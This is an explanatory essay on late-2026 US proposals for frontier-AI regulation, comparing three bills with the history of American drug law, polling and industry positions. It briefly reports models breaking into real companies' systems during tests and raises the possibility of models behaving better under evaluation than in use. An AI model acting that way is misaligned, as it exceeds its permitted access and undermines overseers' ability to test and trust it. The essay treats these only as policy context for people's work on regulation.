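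Eleven AI bills passed out of committee over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. At the end of September, Speaker Mike Johnson said that the ideas in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that agreement was "elusive". In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

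The bills that followed were much stronger. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In the same week as the draft, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing, and would let the government block dangerous models. The table gives the main differences. A dash means the comparison gives no date.

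| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release | The government | The government, whose approval a developer needs before release | The Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
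| When duties begin | – | – | Most after 18 months; emergency halting orders almost at once |

The sharpest change since the summer was on state law. In June and July the sponsors offered federal rules in exchange for preemption, but by December none of the three bills would displace stronger state laws. Trahan's bill had changed on this point after months of pressure from safety groups, which may have lost it Republican support. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, because Maloy, a Utah Republican, is among its sponsors.

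### What each bill would do to a release

Of the bills, the MONITOR Act is the closest to the premarket review that Congress created for drugs in 1938, but it is stricter in one respect, because developers would have to wait for approval. Under the 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale after sixty days if officials did nothing. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. If they are right, the informal licensing that Cato described in the summer was still operating in December, and MONITOR would give developers the statute that both Cato and Anthropic said was missing.

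The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on outside organisations for testing. That spares the government from hiring scarce experts, but a verifier might not be strict with the companies that provide its business. The American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry had a related problem in the 1920s, when the association came to depend on advertising by the firms whose drugs the council judged.

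The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. Internal use matters because a developer can run a powerful model on its own research for months before the public sees it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders, which would give a company in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim.

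SAFE is also the only one of the three that addresses the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban AI research that runs without human involvement. Drug law has no counterpart because a medicine cannot help design a stronger one.

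The main weakness of SAFE is its timetable. If it became law in January 2027, most of its duties would begin only in July 2028. CAISI would need time to recruit evaluators and write standards, and the EU had to postpone part of its AI Act because standards were not ready. But Hashim and colleagues, who favor the bill, call 18 months a very long wait at the present pace of AI. In 1938 Congress gave manufacturers a year to comply with most of the new drug act but made the safety requirement for new drugs effective at once. The SAFE draft makes a smaller exception, letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

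None of these bills was close to becoming law on 5 December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

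## Whether the conditions for binding AI regulation are present

By 5 December 2026 members of Congress had written three bills that would let the government block dangerous AI models, but Congress had passed none of them. The medicine laws suggest six conditions that tend to be in place when a shock leads to a binding law. The table lists each condition with a judgement of whether it is present for a federal law on frontier models.

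| Condition | In place? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm that people can trace | Partly | Families traced children's deaths to chatbots, but frontier dangers have no comparable victims |
| A gap that officials can name | Yes | No statute lets an agency test a model or stop its release |
| A bill that can move quickly | Partly | Three texts exist, but they differ and face a likely veto |
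| Organised supporters outside the industry | Partly | Campaign groups exist, but none has a large membership |
| Firms that cannot or will not block a bill | Partly | The leading developers ask for rules, and other firms and investors resist them |
| An independent channel for news | Yes | The press reports incidents freely, though developers hold much of the evidence |

### Harm that people can trace

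No AI incident has had victims as visible as those of 1937, when about 105 people died in under six weeks after taking one company's product. Inspectors could trace the product from the factory to the patient through shipping records and sales slips.

The deaths of young chatbot users are the closest AI parallel to the medicine disasters, because their parents had saved conversations that connected each death with a named product. California responded with rules for companion chatbots. A law on frontier AI would deal with other dangers, mainly hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI, and investigators have not publicly traced a death to any of these.

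The hacking of autumn 2026 probably harmed more people, but it is harder to trace. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a spate of AI-powered or suspected AI-powered hacks during a series of major technology outages. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone whose. If the attacker used a commercial model, the developer's logs could help trace the attack, as Massengill's shipping records helped trace its product in 1937, but the developer holds the logs. If the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, there may be no record at all. Similarly, newspapers reported the headache powder deaths of 1905 without naming the brand.

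A near miss can sometimes prompt regulation in the way domestic victims would, as thalidomide did in 1962. AI has had several near misses. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure on 30 November that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and it appears to be separate from the weaknesses in older encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in early December. Unlike thalidomide, which injured thousands of children abroad, the encryption findings had no victims.

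### An agency without a statute

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tests models that developers choose to hand over. No statute lets it demand a model, set a binding standard or stop a release. When officials wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June, they used export controls, which were designed for another purpose.

The gap is therefore easy to identify, as it was in 1937, but the agencies are less alike. By 1937 the FDA and its predecessor had enforced a drug law for thirty years, and the recall impressed Congress. CAISI dates from 2023 and has never enforced anything. Its parent department answers to a president who opposes legislation, so CAISI is unlikely to lobby for a bill as the FDA did.

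Staffing is a further problem. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There is not yet a workforce of evaluators like those the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies.

### The bills and the president

Having a text ready mattered in 1938 because Congress could attach the safety rule to a nearly finished bill. The three AI bills would serve this purpose only in part, because their sponsors disagree about who should do the testing and will probably have to reintroduce the bills in January.

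Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November elections and take control in January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto was possible but unlikely. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

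Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful. She thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate on safety. There are some signs of this. One Republican sponsors the SAFE AI Act, and Hashim and colleagues point to an article by Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, who argues that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute expects the veto threat to produce a milder law and, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), sees a chance for light rules that address the main concerns.

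The six conditions do not include the president's support, because the president signed the bill in all four medicine cases. Theodore Roosevelt pressed the Speaker for a vote in 1906, and Kennedy came to support a drug bill within weeks of the thalidomide story. The omission is a weakness in the list, because if a president opposes legislation, a shock has to change his mind as well as that of Congress.

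### Who plays the part of the doctors and the clubwomen

In 1906 the American Medical Association and the women's clubs pressed Congress to pass the food and drug bill. The closest thing to a professional appeal on AI is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signers' employers and reports that chief executives and chief scientists also signed. The number of signers later rose to 1,224.

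The signers wrote that society might "need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, strengthen security and improve oversight. They argued that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it was about preparing for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

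Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. The signers did not endorse a bill, name an agency or propose a penalty, whereas the doctors of 1906 supported a particular bill before the Senate. Like the doctors, the signers have the relevant expertise, but they work for the companies that a law would regulate, and some run them. Their letter shows that many people in the industry are worried, but it cannot take the place of a profession speaking from outside the industry.

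Cryptographers responded to the encryption findings more as doctors had responded to poisonings. Within days of Anthropic's disclosure, they set up an emergency Cryptography Incident Review Group. Officials now have an outside body that can judge how serious such a finding is, though its members have not campaigned for a law.

The organisations that campaign for AI laws, such as Encode Justice and Americans for Responsible Innovation, have drafted and defended bills effectively. But unlike the General Federation of Women's Clubs, they lack a large membership in every state that would write to Congress when its leaders asked.

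### What the companies asked for

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, several company leaders called for limits on AI within hours of one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed proposal. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation based on five principles:

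- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they licensed, would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block both release and internal use.
- Every frontier company would admit evaluators with roughly the access that employees have.
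- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities without human involvement.
- Further rules would moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and it postponed the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

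In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a less definite proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as an agreement among the companies, so unless a government enforced it, it would resemble September's accord more than a statute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game.

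Leaders of other companies also expressed general support. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation".

### Why firms might want a law

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the companies' position with the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two developers each choose to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 1. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the rival does, a developer gains more by racing, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. Each would be better off if a law forced both to slow down. Amodei makes the same point when he says that one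 company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

This gives the companies a sincere reason to want a law, different from that of the vaccine makers in 1902, who mainly wanted to win back customers and keep governments from making vaccine. But such a firm wants a law that binds its rivals at least as tightly as itself.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the requirements imposed fixed costs that a large company selling one family of models could absorb but small firms with many custom models could not. The economic argument is sound, and the vaccine law of 1902 did drive out small makers, but the law also made vaccine much cleaner. A rule can help large firms and protect the public at once, so it is not bad just because Anthropic would benefit.

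Sacks's objection also depends on which developers the law covers. California's law exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, and a federal law could do the same. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Lawmakers would therefore have to choose between exempting small models, which leaves part of the danger in place, and covering them, which imposes the costs that Sacks describes.

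In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks argues more broadly that developers are responsible for safety and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". That position supports the voluntary accord, but it is harder to reconcile with the companies' own statement that they cannot slow down unless their rivals do too.

### Campaign money on both sides

The medicine cases suggest judging an industry by what it pays for as well as what it asks for. In the 2026 midterms, AI money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It campaigned for one light national framework instead of separate state laws. Public First, founded by the former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart,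 supported candidates who favored stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to that side in February 2026.

Brockman therefore helped fund the opponents of strict state laws and later helped write a call for limits on superintelligence. A person can consistently want one shared limit and oppose fifty separate state limits. But a member of Congress voting on a bill will pay more attention to what the committees fund than to an essay. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 campaign to far exceed that of the midterms.

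In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license powerful AI, but Congress did not create one. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the same combination of urgent industry warnings and inaction in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October lawmakers and White House officials saw the industry's leaders as "a monumental political liability." An unpopular industry is less able to block a bill, but its support is also less useful for passing one.

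### The press and the public

In 1905 advertising contracts kept news of harmful medicines out of most papers. Nothing comparable suppresses reporting on AI. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to help pay for Axios's expansion into four more cities, yet in November 2026 Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' strongest internal models were too unsafe to release. Amodei confirmed parts of that report. But journalists usually learn of an incident inside a developer only when the developer or an employee discloses it.

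Large majorities of the public support regulation, but their size depends on the question. Quinnipiac asked about "safety guardrails", which hardly anyone opposes (cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Navigator Research asked whether people wanted more or less regulation (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Harvard CAPS/Harris survey asked about a new regulator (MediaPost's *Poll*, 2026), and an AP-NORC survey asked about priorities for the government (Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A January 2022 poll, taken before ChatGPT's release, asked about approval in advance (cited in a passage reprinted in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024).

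| What respondents supported or believed | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| The US should establish safety guardrails for AI systems | 91% | Quinnipiac |
| The government should prioritise keeping AI under human control | About 80% | AP-NORC, autumn 2026 |
| A bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% | Harvard CAPS/Harris, autumn 2026 |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 66% (12% wanted less) | Navigator, October 2026 |
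| AI is developing too fast | 64% | AP-NORC, autumn 2026 |
| A regulator should approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does | 52% | January 2022 |

Different firms asked these questions of different people at different times, so small gaps mean little. Still, it is plausible that support is widest for the vaguest measure, and two other autumn surveys fit this pattern. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a vast majority would require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports distrust of big technology companies in both parties.

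The party split is unusually small. In Navigator's poll, 74 per cent of Democrats, 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of independents wanted more regulation, and overall support had risen six points since December 2025. But respondents ranked AI below inflation and the economy. Senators can safely vote against a bill that two-thirds of voters favor if few of those voters would change their vote over it, as senators did for years before 1906. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), people also have little confidence in either party's handling of AI, so neither has yet gained much from the issue.

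The election is weak evidence of how voters felt about AI, because they chose between parties on many subjects at once and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Parthasarathy read the result as a sign that voters were "unhappy about AI", and Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country.

### Is a frontier model like a drug?

An "FDA for AI" usually means what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. A regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling the product. This veto makes companies test more carefully, because they cannot sell without good results. A drug company also has a reason to behave well toward the regulator, because it regularly has new products to submit.

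Carpenter, who wrote a leading history of the FDA, and Ezell doubt that this system would work for AI if Congress simply copied it. A drug stays the same after approval, but a company that buys access to an AI model can train it further or connect it to other software, and either change can make it more dangerous. It is then unclear which version the regulator has approved.

The harms are also harder to measure. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they can detect the damage and estimate its likelihood from a large trial. Nobody has an agreed list of what could go wrong with AI or a reliable way to estimate the odds. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, but testers mostly look for problems that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the tests that regulators ran on financial institutions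 before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

A third difference is that an AI model, unlike a failed drug on a laboratory shelf, can cause harm without reaching the market. A thief can copy an unreleased model, and in 2026 models from several developers broke into real companies' systems during tests. A rule like the one from 1938, which applies when a product goes on sale, would have come too late to stop those break-ins. This is a good argument for the clauses on internal use in the SAFE AI Act and in Amodei's outline.

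Other events have weakened the objections. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell could not tell whether the industry would consist of a few large developers, which a regulator can watch, or many small ones. Frontier development now looks more like a few large developers, and the six companies that signed the White House accord include most of the leading American ones. Laws in California and the EU have also defined the regulated product, though imperfectly, by the amount of computing used to train it.

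The history of drug regulation suggests that rules can come before good methods of measurement. When Congress required "adequate tests" of new drugs in 1938, drug testing was primitive, and one of the drafters of the original bill had doubted that officials had the science for a general licensing system. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics over most of a century. They conclude that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet but could develop, and that lighter rules could help to create them. Their main reservation is that the worst AI harms might leave no chance to learn from experience, which is a reason to start learning early.

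### The arguments for and against an "FDA for AI"

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency and called "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It still defended the comparison as a source of lessons, the most important being that regulators have the most power before a product reaches the market. A company whose product can be blocked has every reason to comply, whereas a rich company can treat a later fine as a cost of doing business. The FDA's record on monitoring and recalls after approval is weaker.

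The second lesson was that drug companies learned much of what they know about how medicines work because they had to produce evidence for the regulator. AI Now thought a similar duty might make AI developers study and document their systems better. It also wanted proof that AI products work, as the 1962 amendments required for drugs, because risks can't be weighed against benefits that haven't been measured. It acknowledged the FDA's faults, including its dependence on fees from the companies it reviews.

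AI Now thought the approach suited particular uses of AI, such as a tool for diagnosing patients, better than the general models they are built on. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, free-market writers who opposed a new agency, reached a similar view in 2023. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, they argued that the dangers of AI in transport have little in common with those in music, and that existing agencies already understand their own fields. They also thought a single AI regulator would soon serve the leading companies' interests.

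The point about expertise holds for biased hiring software and bad medical advice. It works less well for hacking or the design of biological weapons, because the same general model can enable either, whatever product a company builds on it. No existing transport or medical agency is responsible for what an unreleased model does in a developer's laboratory.

Thierer and Chilson also warned that developers update AI systems weekly or daily, so an official review could be out of date before it ended. Under the 1938 act's basic sixty-day wait, a developer that released a new version every week would have about eight versions awaiting review. A regulator would have to limit its reviews to large changes and define which changes count as large. The FDA faces a milder form of this problem when a manufacturer changes an approved drug.

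The Cato Institute objects that officials could use approval regulation to delay the products of companies they dislike, and that the danger is greater for AI because AI products can create speech. The episode of June 2026 gives this objection some support. Cato still wants a statute to replace the current informal controls, but its demand that federal law preempt state laws is hard to meet. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework helps only if it displaces state laws, and none of the three December bills would displace stronger state laws.

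### Would a warning shot lead to good policy?

Writers on AI risk call a serious but survivable incident a warning shot, and some hope that one would make governments act. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this hope in an October 2022 essay, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but Soares pointed out that governments had still not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. That field is small, depends heavily on public money and has no large industry behind it. If governments could not restrict it after such a disaster, he argued, they would hardly restrict AI, which is worth far more.

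One weakness of the comparison is that experts still dispute whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. A harm with a disputed cause is a poor warning, as was the case with the Camden vaccine deaths of 1901. Governments have also restricted the research at times. The United States paused funding for some of it in 2014, after nonfatal accidents at federal laboratories, and lifted the pause in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federally funded work that officials considered dangerous. These measures were partial, and the second came five years after the pandemic began, so they are better evidence that governments act than that they act adequately.

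The medicine cases are a stronger reply. The St. Louis deaths led to a licensing law within eight months, and the elixir deaths led to a safety rule that would have stopped the elixir. But the same history supports Soares on other points. Jamaica ginger paralysed thousands without producing a drug law, and the meat scandal of 1906 helped pass a labelling law that left poisonous medicines on sale. Governments can respond well to a warning, but they do not do so reliably.

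Much depends on what legislation is ready beforehand. No frontier AI bill existed when Soares wrote, but legislators now have three. The warnings of 2026 made those bills stricter. They also produced a voluntary testing scheme, an accord without penalties and an 18-day export ban that both Anthropic and Cato thought arbitrary. The response so far is better than Soares might have predicted but much weaker than the companies say they need.

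### Two differences from the medicine cases

Officials restricted an AI model before Congress had passed any AI law. The FDA had no such power in 1937, and its weakness became an argument for the 1938 act. An administration that can already stop a model with a letter has less need of a statute, and might not want one that gave companies hearings and appeals. But this informal power gives companies a reason to accept a law, which would replace unpredictable rules with clear ones. In his outline, Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process" for this reason.

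The other difference is how fast the technology changes. The 1938 act took five years to pass, and an AI bill introduced five years before December 2026 would predate ChatGPT by almost a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes legislators as slow. He writes that in about four years, models went from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

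A slow legislature can pass a law that keeps up with a fast industry if it leaves the details to an agency, as Congress did in 1938 when it let officials decide which tests were adequate. But the agency needs staff and standards before the law's duties have much effect, so such a law still starts slowly, as most of the SAFE AI Act would.

### Which event would lead to which rule

The table is a judgement based on a handful of medicine cases and the state of the bills in early December 2026. It assumes that the bills return in the new Congress in similar form.

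| Event | Conditions it would meet | Most plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths that investigators trace to one developer's model | Visible harm, and loss of the industry's power to resist | Compulsory testing, with a power to block release and internal use |
| A destructive attack with an open model | Visible harm, but no company to answer for it | Prosecutions, export controls and security duties for essential services |
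| More deaths of young chatbot users | Visible harm and sympathetic supporters | Chatbot safeguards, age limits and lawsuits |
| More break-ins during developers' tests, with nobody hurt | A near miss and a named gap | Compulsory incident reports and outside audits |
| A company's private discovery of a dangerous ability | A near miss that mainly officials understand | Executive restrictions and voluntary delays |
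| No new shock | None beyond those already in place | Disclosure rules, mostly from the states |

The first row describes the most likely route to premarket review. For it to happen, the victims would have to be identifiable, the developer's logs would have to show what the model did, and the developer would have to be unable to blame someone else's modifications. The president would also have to drop his opposition, as Kennedy did in 1962, or enough Republicans would have to break with him. Even then, the law might not suit the harm well, because Congress would probably adopt whichever bill was closest to ready.

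A scandal over another issue could also help an AI law pass. In early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in hearings about whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed, according to Hashim and colleagues. The direct remedy would be tighter export controls, but sponsors could add safety rules to a popular bill on chips and pass them without an AI disaster, much as the reformers of 1906 got a medicine law through the House during a scandal about meat.
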